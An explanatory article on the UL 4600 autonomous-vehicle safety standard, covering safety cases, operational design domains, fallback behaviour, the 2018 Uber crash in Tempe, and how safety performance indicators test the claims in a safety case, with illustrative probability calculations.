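# UL 4600: operational design domains, safety performance indicators and what a comparable regime for general AI would need

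## What UL 4600 is and the ideas it rests on

UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other machines that move without human supervision. Its full title is the Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products. Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit standards body, published it on 1 April 2020. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020), it was the car industry's first dedicated standard for fully autonomous vehicles.

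A developer who follows UL 4600 must write down an argument that the vehicle is safe, back it with evidence, and maintain both for as long as the vehicle is in service. "We're standardizing the safety case," Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, told the magazine. The standard contains no list of tests, though readers who know UL from its product certifications might expect one.

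### Safety cases and operational design domains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The definition in UL 4600 comes from Defence Standard 00-56, a British military document, as Koopman and Widen note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The argument has the shape of a tree. At the top stands one claim, meaning a single statement that is either true or false. Lower claims support it, and each branch ends in evidence. For an invented campus shuttle, one branch might run like this:

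- Claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe when it carries passengers round the campus loop in daylight.
- Sub-claim: on that loop, the shuttle detects pedestrians early enough to stop for them.
- Evidence: test results giving the rate of missed pedestrians and the rate of false detections.

A full safety case would need many more branches, for the brakes, the doors, the software updates and so on. The sub-claim in this branch could be false even if the test results are sound, for example because the tests took place in summer and the students wear dark coats in winter.

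The top claim covers only the campus loop in daylight. Engineers call such a set of conditions an operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), in which the engineering society SAE International sets out its levels of driving automation. *J3016* defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

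SAE defines the ODD in terms of what the vehicle is designed for. In a safety case, the ODD also marks out where the developer claims the vehicle is safe. This is a further claim, because a developer can design a vehicle for rain and still have poor evidence about how it behaves in rain. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) say that the developer must justify the claim that a function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context, and that the ODD specification often captures that context.

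An ODD exit occurs when conditions change during a drive and the vehicle ends up outside its ODD, whether or not it detects this. The vehicle then needs a fallback, a way to reach an acceptably safe state when it cannot continue, such as stopping in its lane. SAE International leaves it to the driving system to determine when a change in conditions calls for fallback, which works only for changes the system can detect. Koopman and Widen consider detection the harder part of the problem. They point out that if the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the vehicle may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and it will have no indication that anything is wrong.

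### Assume-guarantee contracts

Computer scientists have a stricter version of the same idea, called an assume-guarantee contract. It is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its environment and G is what the component guarantees whenever A holds. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) defines a valid environment as one that satisfies A, and a valid implementation as one that satisfies the implication A ⇒ G, "if A, then G".

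An implication from an assumption A to a guarantee G is false only when A holds and G fails. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines contracts this way, so a state satisfies a contract if it lies outside the assumption or if the guarantee holds. When the assumption fails, the contract therefore places no limit on the component's behaviour.

Narter and colleagues show this with the example of an automated emergency brake, using partly illustrative numbers. The safety guarantee is that the car's speed one second from now, in metres per second, will be no greater than the present distance to the obstacle, in metres, minus one. The car, however, follows its speed command only to within half a metre per second. If the obstacle is 1.2 metres away, the guarantee permits a speed of 0.2 metres per second, but the car may still be rolling at 0.5 under a command of zero. No controller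 can guarantee a lower speed, so the contract assumes that the obstacle is never nearer than 1.5 metres.

That assumption is false if a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars one metre ahead. The proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees that the car will avoid her. The contract also uses the measured distance, so if the sensors miss the pedestrian, the controller can satisfy the contract and the car can still hit her.

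### The ODD as the assumption

For a whole vehicle, the ODD serves as A. The developer argues that if the roads, weather and traffic are as the ODD describes them, the vehicle is acceptably safe, which is G. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* uses the ODD this way, restricting where a driving system is valid to limit what its safety case has to cover. The match is not exact, because a complete A would also include conditions on the vehicle itself, such as calibrated sensors and brakes that respond as the model of the car predicts, and developers may record those elsewhere.

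Whether A is true is a separate matter from whether the software is correct. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the relation down for physical systems under computer control. An analyst proves a guarantee about a model of the system, together with material such as its training data. Passengers and pedestrians need a guarantee about the real system in its real surroundings. To get from one to the other takes an extra premise:

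(guarantee proved for the model) and (assumptions true of the real case) ⇒ (guarantee true of the real system)

A proof about the software can supply the first premise but not the second, which is about streets, weather and other people and has to be checked by observation. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", the assumption that the data a system meets in use follow the same statistical pattern as the data used to train and calibrate it. Engineers can test that assumption, but it can hold in July and fail in January. A developer has some control over A, for instance by programming the vehicle never to leave a mapped area, but A then depends on the map, which may be out of date.

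Engineers often leave such assumptions vague. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified, and those about neural networks were rarely stated, though driverless cars depend heavily on all three.

The comparison with contracts is imperfect because the designer of a software component can show that A ⇒ G and leave it to somebody else to make A true. Older safety practice relied on human operators in much the same way. For example, an aircraft's safety case could assume moderate weather because a pilot was there to avoid storms. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless vehicle has no such operator, so by default its own driving system must keep it within its ODD. The system may have to refuse a trip, or respond acceptably when a sudden downpour puts the vehicle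 outside its limits. UL 4600 partly reflects this view, since a developer who excludes a condition from the ODD must still argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. Koopman and Widen would go further and remove the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case.

### Origin and editions

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A month later Mike Wagner, chief executive of the autonomy-safety company Edge Case Research, spoke at an Underwriters Laboratories event, and Deborah Prince, a standards manager there, began talking to him about the project that became UL 4600. Koopman, chief technology officer at Edge Case Research and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the technical work. A panel of 31 experts approved the text after hundreds of outside comments. According to Mobility Engineering,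 the panel included people from Uber, Aurora, Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the Center for Auto Safety and the US Department of Transportation. The voting draft of December 2019 is still free to read and differs only in minor ways from the first edition.

The second edition, dated 15 March 2022, revised the requirements for safety cases, risk assessment and sensors, among others. *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2022) explains that Underwriters Laboratories had also been preparing a separate standard for trucks, UL 4600-2, but dropped it when panel members decided that automated trucks and cars did not differ enough to need two documents. (The standards body now publishes as UL Standards & Engagement.) The third edition, dated 17 March 2023, covered trucks by adding examples specific to trucking.

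The third edition of UL 4600 seems to be the latest. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists it in its web store as UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) and labels it the most recent. In 2020 the publisher expected to update the standard about once a year.

### Scope and structure

The standard assumes that nobody is supervising the vehicle. UL (2023) gives the example of a car that should never hand control to an occupant but does so anyway, with three seconds' warning. The standard covers the wrongful handover but not whether three seconds is long enough for a person to take over, because that is a question about human drivers. It excludes remote driving for the same reason, to the extent that its safety depends on the remote human.

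The scope is otherwise wide. The safety case must cover what the standard calls the "item", which includes any infrastructure, remote services and support processes that the vehicle's safety relies on. The developer also cannot assume orderly roads. In one of UL's examples, a vehicle is sent to park in an unmarked open field among cows and hay bales. That situation is in scope unless the safety case specifically disclaims it.

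Each clause states a requirement and is followed by prompt elements, which are points that the safety case must or should consider. Each prompt element is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. One highly recommended element is to add up the risks of the whole item instead of judging each hazard on its own. Koopman described the prompts to Mobility Engineering as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions, and they extend to lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. A developer may skip prompts that don't apply to its vehicle but must not treat the list as complete, and UL expects design teams to add to it.

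Clause 8.4.1 of the voting draft illustrates how specific the requirements are. It concerns the claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the developer must support this claim with at least the rate of missed objects and the rate of ghost objects, and may add other measures. The developer decides how to run the tests.

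Two related international standards address narrower sources of harm. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in the vehicle, and ISO 21448 covers shortfalls of the intended function, where nothing has broken but the specification has a gap or the sensors are not good enough. UL 4600 provides the framework for the overall safety case, and a developer can count conformance with either standard towards that case.

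### Who checks the case, and against what

To establish conformance, the development team carries out a self-assessment, and an independent assessor then reviews the safety case. The assessor can be an employee of the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to bring in an outside firm. According to his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, the development team examines the technical substance of the safety case during the self-assessment, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable.

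The public also learns little from the outcome. A developer that conforms receives no certificate and need not announce this. The assessment report states how far the developer has met the requirements but does not disclose the safety case.

The standard also sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for safety, and it requires no particular technology, according to UL's summary. A car without lidar (laser ranging), for example, can conform. The argument for this approach in 2020 was that the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, so fixed requirements might soon have been wrong. The drawback is that developers set their own safety threshold, because UL 4600 counts a vehicle as "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, which the developer writes. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives developers latitude, though developers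 must also provide a suitable argument that the vehicle meets the goal they have set. As a continuing check after launch, the standard requires developers to tie measured quantities, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in the safety case and monitor them in the field.

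## Snow outside the stated domain: how UL 4600 treats environment assumptions

A developer can make a safety case easier to write by leaving difficult conditions out of the ODD. UL 4600 allows this, and UL expects developers to do it often. But snow can fall on a vehicle whether or not its ODD includes snow, so the developer must argue that the exclusion itself is safe. UL gives two short examples of such arguments, one about snow and one about unpaved roads.

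### Snow during a trip

Suppose a developer excludes snow from the ODD of a driverless taxi. The operator can keep the taxis parked when snow is forecast, but unforecast snow may start during a trip, so UL still includes it in the safety case. In UL's example, the developer argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. The developer also argues, with evidence, that snow will be rare enough where the vehicle is deployed that the extra risk from occasional in-lane stops is acceptable.

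The developer needs the argument about frequency because an in-lane stop is itself dangerous. A driver behind may not be able to brake in time on the same snow, and the stopped taxi may block an ambulance. The stop also depends on tyre grip, which snow reduces.

Because snowfall varies by place, the safety argument for the same taxi and software could be good in Phoenix and hopeless in Buffalo. A developer that expands to a new city therefore has to redo this part of the safety case, even if it changes no code.

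UL gives no figures, so the ones that follow are invented. Suppose that unforecast snow falls on 1 trip in 5,000, that the taxi always notices and stops in its lane, and that 1 in 10,000 of these stops injures somebody. The risk per trip is then:

(1 / 5,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 50,000,000

That is one injury in 50 million trips. If snow turns out to be three times as common, the figure becomes one injury in about 17 million trips. A fleet that makes 10 million trips a year would then have one injury every 20 months instead of one every five years. The taxi is no worse than before, and the developer could repeat every test of its brakes and software without finding anything wrong. The error is in the assumed frequency of snow, which the developer can only check by measuring it, for instance with a safety performance indicator that counts trips interrupted by snow.

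Measuring the rate of snowy trips takes longer than one might expect from the number of trips, because snow comes in storms. At the assumed rate, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day would average 73 snowy trips a year, but all 73 could fall on one afternoon, and the following year could have none. One mild winter is therefore weak evidence, even with tens of thousands of trips. An injury rate based on single stopped taxis may also be too low when a storm stops dozens of them across the same city within an hour.

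The calculation also assumes that the taxi always detects the snow. Suppose it fails to do so on 1 snowy trip in 100 and drives on, and that 1 in 100 of those drives injures somebody. This would add one injury per 50 million trips, roughly doubling the total.

### Roads that lose their markings

UL's other example concerns a developer that excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer's main argument is that mapping and geofencing (using a software boundary to keep the vehicle within an approved area) will exclude all such roads. UL adds that a road crew may strip the surface and markings from an approved road while traffic continues to use it, so the developer must also argue that it will identify such roads quickly.

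In this case the vehicle can leave its ODD without crossing the geofence, because the map does not yet reflect a change to the road. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer takes two days to learn that a road is being repaved, and that its vehicles use the road 20 times a day. They would make 40 trips on a road that the safety case excludes. Testing the assumption here means measuring the delay between the start of the roadworks and the update of the map.

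A geofence does not help with conditions, such as snow, that have no fixed location. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argue in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* that validating a self-driving car takes far more than geofencing.

Refusing to drive somewhere can also create risk. In one of UL's scenarios, a building is on fire, the street is full of people, hoses and burning debris, and several injured people at the exits are calling driverless taxis to take them to urgent care. A developer could exclude fire scenes from the ODD, but it would then have to consider what happens to the people it refuses to pick up, and to a taxi that turns into the street before anyone has reported the fire.

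UL 4600 covers the vehicle's whole life, so it also covers changes slower than a fire or a repaving project. These include changes in the environment that may affect the ODD, in the types of object on the road and in how road users behave. For example, a city may have no rental scooters when the developer writes the safety case and thousands two years later. The safety argument could then be out of date even if the ODD description is still accurate about roads and weather.

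### Describing the domain

Before excluding snow, a developer has to define it. An ODD's limits usually come from limits of the machine. Hawkins's *Practical guidance* gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. The ODD description should then cover lighting. Other limits come from how well the vehicle can drive.

Several bodies have published vocabularies for such descriptions. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme connected with SAE, issued a lexicon, AVSC (2020), so that developers and transport authorities would use the same terms. It provides labels, definitions and, where applicable, measurement ranges. AVSC also wanted users' expectations to match what the vehicles can do.

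The international standard ISO 34503 is more formal. It requires ODDs to be defined in a set format, using a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions. The standard applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, at which the system does all the driving but only within its ODD. At level 5 the ODD is unlimited. ISO intends the taxonomy for use in safety cases, among other things.

OpenODD, a related scheme from the standards association ASAM, is an example of such a hierarchy. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), its top level has three categories: scenery, environment and dynamic objects. Snowfall would come under environment, a road without markings under scenery, and a pedestrian under dynamic objects. Each category divides into more detailed attributes, in a form that both people and software can read.

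This detail is needed because vague terms leave the ODD's boundary unclear. "No snow" could mean no falling snow, no snow on the ground, or no snow heavy enough to affect the sensors. A taxi that drives through a few flakes would be outside its ODD under the first definition but inside it under the third, so two engineers counting ODD exits from the same log could get different totals.

Even with a precise description of its ODD, a vehicle needs a way to detect snow. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of ISO 34503, excludes from its scope both the basic test procedures for ODD attributes and the requirements for monitoring them. A developer could follow the draft's format, exclude snowfall above a stated rate, and still build a vehicle that cannot measure snowfall. Like the draft, the AVSC lexicon is a tool for communication. UL 4600 requires the developer to argue in the safety case that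 the vehicle can detect excluded conditions.

### Detecting an exit and responding to it

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) contains a worked argument of this kind for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The truck has to determine the relevant conditions correctly, which the example develops for road type and snowfall. It then has to compare its observations with what the ODD permits and classify any mismatch as an ODD exit. A separate claim is that this classification leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safer state.

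Each of these claims can fail while the others hold. A truck may measure snowfall accurately but compare it with a limit that somebody entered in the wrong units. It may also detect that it has left its stated domain but keep driving because the message never reaches the software that plans its path.

The truck in this example checks conditions that its designers thought to name. Systems that rely on machine learning have a further problem, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains by distinguishing the ODD from the developer's model of it. Because the model is an approximation, it covers some parts of the ODD inadequately. A vehicle can therefore be inside its ODD and still encounter something its software is not prepared for, such as the construction worker in yellow clothing whom it does not recognise as a person. A check on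 weather and road type would not detect this problem. Out-of-distribution detection methods try to identify such cases, for instance by flagging inputs that look unlike the training data.

If the vehicle does not detect that it has left its ODD, it may continue to drive normally for a while. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical vehicle that can still drive outside its ODD but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Nobody would notice a problem until a fault occurred, and whether the vehicle could then stop safely might depend on luck. In the snow example, the taxi would drive well enough on a snow-covered road but could no longer make the in-lane stop on which its safety case relies.

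Sharp limits also cause problems. The same paper considers an ODD that ends when communication delay exceeds 250 milliseconds, or when humidity reaches 90%. If the real value hovers around the limit, the vehicle may move in and out of its ODD many times without anyone noticing. The same could happen to a taxi in light flurries, and if it responded to each crossing, it would keep stopping and starting in traffic. A developer could avoid this by letting the taxi resume only after the snow has stayed well below the limit for some minutes, much as a thermostat switches on at one temperature and off at another. The taxi would then spend longer stopped in its lane, however, so the injury rate per stop might rise.

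The vehicle does not always have to stop. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) distinguishes degraded operation from a transition to a minimal risk condition. Slowing down would be one form of degraded operation. A minimal risk condition is less risky than carrying on, but the risk can still be considerable if carrying on would be very dangerous.

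Engineers can verify parts of the fallback mathematically. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes a supervisor for an automated vehicle with a fallback routine that stops the vehicle at a safe position when normal operating conditions no longer hold. Such a proof assumes that the snow sensor sends the supervisor the right signal, so the developer still has to check that in real weather.

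### Whether the list can ever be complete

Everything so far concerns conditions that the developer has thought of. Koopman and Fratrik tried to list what a developer should consider, drawing on their experience with various autonomous vehicle projects. The US road safety regulator's 2017 guidance had named road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik found that the "other" category was extensive and hard to enumerate without significant experience. Their lists include temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation, funeral processions, endangered animals, smashed insects on a sensor, and chairs people put out to reserve parking spaces. They describe these lists as "almost certainly incomplete".

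The larger problem is that conditions combine. Koopman and Fratrik sort their factors along four axes: the ODD, the objects and events that the vehicle must handle, its own manoeuvres, and its response to faults. They argue that a developer must generally address every combination, either by handling it or by declaring it outside the intended operation. Just 30 items on each axis would give 810,000 combinations. Some combinations, such as a left turn in low sun with a cyclist present and a dirty camera, may be dangerous even though the developer has dealt with each item separately.

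Koopman and Fratrik argue that developers should not dismiss combinations of conditions as unlikely without rigorous justification, because unlikely events happen frequently to some vehicle in a large fleet. If an event occurs once in a million trips, a fleet making 100,000 trips a day would encounter it about every ten days. UL requires the same kind of justification for snow. Their list of ODD factors therefore covers the expected distribution of conditions, including which ones are rare but still in scope.

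*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) gives a more basic reason for doubt: traffic is an open world where almost anything can happen. A vehicle that allowed for this by driving with extreme caution would be of little use as transport. Narrowing the ODD is more practical, and Koopman and Fratrik note that many vehicles can avoid a large part of the list this way. For example, a shuttle that never leaves a campus need not recognise a toll booth.

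A narrow ODD does not settle how to treat conditions that nobody listed. If the ODD lists what the vehicle may drive in, an unlisted condition is outside it, but the vehicle has to recognise something its designers never considered. If the ODD lists only what the vehicle must avoid, an unlisted condition is inside it, and the developer has unknowingly claimed that the vehicle is safe there. UL has chosen a default for at least one subject. Unstructured surroundings, such as the field of cows and hay bales, stay in scope if the developer says nothing about them. This makes the developer responsible for omissions but does not help the developer find them.

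### Tempe, 2018: pedestrians outside a crosswalk

The Uber crash in Tempe shows what can happen when a developer leaves such an assumption unstated. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a point without a crosswalk. The automated system was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

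Uber allowed the system to drive on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. It did not restrict driving in the dark. The software could not be engaged off the mapped routes, but operators were responsible for following the weather limits. On the night of the crash, the vehicle was within these limits and therefore inside its ODD. It was travelling at just under 45 mph on a mapped route, and the road was dry and lit.

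The limits did not cover where pedestrians cross. The software assigned goals to detected objects and used those goals to predict where each would go. It did not give a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Whenever her classification changed, the software also discarded the record of where she had been. According to an earlier NTSB document quoted by Fortune (2019), the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

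The vehicle's own data give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; no path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
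| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering round her is no longer possible; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
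| 0.02 | 39.0 | (none recorded) | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but for about four of those seconds the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. By the end of that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and in such cases the system was designed to slow the car only gradually. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

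The missing assumption was one of several causes. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Including midblock crossing among the goals the software could assign would probably not have helped by itself, because it would have assigned that goal only to an object it had classified as a pedestrian.

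After the crash, Uber added that goal and made the software keep an object's track when its classification changed. Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. However, Uber ran this test itself and already knew the details of the crash.

UL 4600 came later, and it still excludes prototype road tests to the extent that the safety argument relies on a human driver. But the reasoning in the snow example applies here too. If Uber had written down the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, it would have had to argue that exceptions were rare or that the vehicle could handle them.

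Uber had good evidence that jaywalkers were not rare. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers while testing, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB report and "occasionally" according to another. Uber's operator training included exercises with motorised dummies, in which trainees practised looking out for jaywalkers. The year after the crash, Koopman and Fratrik listed crossing midblock alongside speeding as common human rule-breaking.

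## One incident in 100 million kilometres: how safety performance indicators test a claim

A safety case depends on assumptions about the world, such as how often snow will interrupt a trip or where people will cross the road. UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking these assumptions after launch, mainly through safety performance indicators (SPIs). In Tempe, for example, Uber could have counted the jaywalkers its test cars met per thousand kilometres and compared the count with the assumptions in the software design. This SPI would have connected what Uber's operators already knew about jaywalkers to a particular claim and shown that the claim was doubtful.

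### What makes a measurement an SPI

UL 4600 at first described SPIs broadly, as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman and Aaron Kane found this too loose, because people could apply the label to measurements that have little to do with safety. Their paper, *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), requires an SPI to have a metric whose value rests on evidence, a threshold to compare it with, and a claim in the safety case that depends on the result. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard now uses this definition.

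The metric can be a rate, such as incidents per million kilometres or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. It has to be measured, so a failure rate derived from theory doesn't count. Comparing the metric with the threshold gives true or false, and Koopman and Kane call a false result an SPI violation. The last part of the definition is the claim, the statement in the safety case that a violation calls into question.

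Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera with 1% false negatives, meaning that it misses 1% of the objects it should detect. That number is a metric but not yet an SPI, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the rest of the vehicle and on where it drives. To see why, take an invented vehicle with three sensors that each miss 1% of pedestrians. The vehicle accepts whatever the majority of them report. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is:

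3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about one pedestrian in 3,400. But the camera and the lidar may both struggle in heavy rain. If the lidar misses half of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the majority is wrong for at least one pedestrian in 200, even though the camera's own miss rate is still 1%.

To turn the camera's miss rate into an SPI, the developer has to add a claim with a threshold, for example that the camera misses no more than 2% of pedestrians within 40 metres. The developer would also want an SPI for the assumption that the sensors fail independently, such as the rate at which two of them miss the same object.

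Missed objects are hard to count in the field because a vehicle has no direct record of what it failed to detect. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), Koopman suggests using disagreement between sensors. When two sensors detect an object and a third does not, the vehicle can record a probable miss by the third and still behave safely. This method cannot record the most dangerous case, a pedestrian whom all three sensors miss.

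### Performance measures, safety monitors and aviation

Companies also track key performance indicators, or KPIs, which measure progress and product quality. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with how often the car crashes. If jerky cornering turned out to predict crashes, the developer could add a claim about it to the safety case, set a threshold and use the same measurement as an SPI.

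An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, which is software that checks for danger during a drive and can slow or stop the vehicle. Some SPI violations may also trigger a shutdown, but often a single vehicle can do nothing about them. Some become visible only when engineers look back at the whole fleet. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between safety monitoring, which continuously observes so that a vehicle can adapt its driving to the present risk, and safety performance monitoring, which evaluates how well the whole approach to safety is working over a longer period.

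The term "safety performance indicator" (SPI) comes from aviation, where it has a narrower meaning. According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the International Civil Aviation Organization's safety manual defines an SPI as a measure of the level of safety a system has achieved. Aviation authorities usually express it as a frequency, such as serious incidents per 10,000 flight hours. UL 4600 includes such measures but extends the term to technical performance and the design process, so an SPI can also count software defects found before the vehicle carries passengers.

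### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm or near-harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries. A leading indicator measures something that the developer expects to change before harm occurs. Koopman's 2020 post describes several kinds:

- How often faults and hazards occur. A design may allow for the loss of one network packet in a million. If the vehicles are losing every tenth packet, some corrupted data is probably getting through undetected.
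- How often a backup hides a failure. If one of two redundant computers crashes every ten minutes, passengers may notice nothing, but both computers will fail together much sooner than the developer calculated.
- How often the vehicle meets surprises, for example objects that it classifies with low confidence.
- How often fallbacks work. A fallback that succeeds 90% of the time when the safety case assumed 99% fails ten times as often as planned.

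Near misses and traffic violations are harder to classify. Like crashes, they happen after launch and concern the behaviour of the whole vehicle, but developers use them to predict crashes. Koopman treats them as partly leading indicators.

One of his examples of a surprise is an object whose classification keeps changing, as Elaine Herzberg's did in Uber's software. If the software had also done this with pedestrians on earlier drives, an SPI that counted such changes could have revealed the weakness before anyone was hurt.

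Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. The most obvious reason is that people would have to be hurt before the developer learned anything. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that no developer should launch a car it suspects is unsafe and then wait for several fatal crashes before acting.

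Koopman and Wagner also describe a circular problem. A developer must run a large fleet to gather enough crash data, but it needs confidence in the vehicle's safety before it can justify running one. They would accept less certainty at launch if the developer has tested as much as is practicable, followed rigorous engineering practice, built a strong safety culture and committed to learning from field data, including near misses. The risk is that a company under commercial pressure will launch early and treat the commitment as a formality. Koopman and Wagner warn against this and reject the argument that quality at launch can be low because later updates will fix the bugs.

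Regulators face the same choice of indicators. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written with Britain's planned regulator for automated vehicles in mind, concludes that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough and recommends combining leading and lagging indicators.

### From definition to recalibration: chapter 16

Chapter 16 of UL 4600, which Ratiu and colleagues go through clause by clause, covers metrics and SPIs. It first requires developers to include SPIs in the safety case. The clauses that follow cover the indicators from definition to revision.

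Defining SPIs means choosing which claims to measure. Laxman and colleagues say there is no widely used method for this, and they propose one. Safety experts give each of the lowest-level claims two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how far they accept it and one for how much information they have. A formula converts the two ratings into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If a claim's uncertainty exceeds a limit, the engineers raise doubts about the claim and try to answer them with evidence. They define an SPI when only field data can settle a doubt.

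Laxman and colleagues try this method on a function that steers cars through roadworks. One claim is that the variables for controlling the car's motion are well defined. The experts are undecided about it (0.5) and have little information (0.4), so its uncertainty is 0.6, well above the limit of 0.2. The engineers define two SPIs for it, one for the upper limit of the control signal and one for the lower. A weakness of the method is that it directs attention to claims the experts already doubt, so a false claim that everyone confidently accepts would get no SPI.

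Developers must then collect both the SPI violations and the underlying measurements. A note elsewhere in the standard requires them to record which product version each measurement belongs to, because data from last year's software could otherwise make this year's look safe.

When an SPI is violated, engineers analyse the cause. Ratiu and colleagues also expect them to update the estimated risk if the SPI was lagging, and to judge the potential for future losses if it was leading. Engineers have less time to respond when the fleet is larger, because a defect that leads to a crash once in ten million kilometres will do so after years in a small fleet and within days in a very large one.

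The response can be a change to the software, its training data or the safety case itself. If that would take too long, the operator can restrict the vehicles in the meantime, for instance by lowering their speed, closing an area to them or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

The last step is to check the indicators themselves. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing predictions based on leading metrics with later results from lagging ones, and using the difference to recalibrate the leading metrics. For example, a developer might assume that there are 100 near misses for every crash. If it wants no more than one crash per 100 million km, it would set the threshold for near misses at one per million km. If field data then show a crash for every 30 near misses, a fleet that just meets the threshold would have about three crashes per 100 million km. The developer would have to lower the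 threshold to about 0.3 near misses per million km. Its estimate of the ratio would remain rough for a long time, however, because it depends on a small number of crashes.

### Testing a budget of one incident per 100 million km

One incident can disprove a claim that the vehicle never enters a closed road, but many claims in a safety case concern rates. Koopman and Kane write that when an SPI is false, the associated claim "has been falsified", though one of their own examples doesn't fit this. A developer has a budget of 1 incident of a particular type per 100 million km, and a vehicle has such an incident. Koopman and Kane point out that this does not necessarily invalidate the safety case, because it may be the one incident in the budget. Engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history to see whether there is a trend.

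The Poisson distribution shows how much a given history can tell them. It applies if incidents happen independently of each other and at a constant rate. If the expected number of incidents is λ, the probability of exactly k incidents is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

A fleet that exactly meets the budget would have 0.5 incidents on average over 50 million km. The probability of no incidents is 60.7% and of exactly one is 30.3%, which leaves a 9% probability of two or more. The probability of three or more is about 1.4%.

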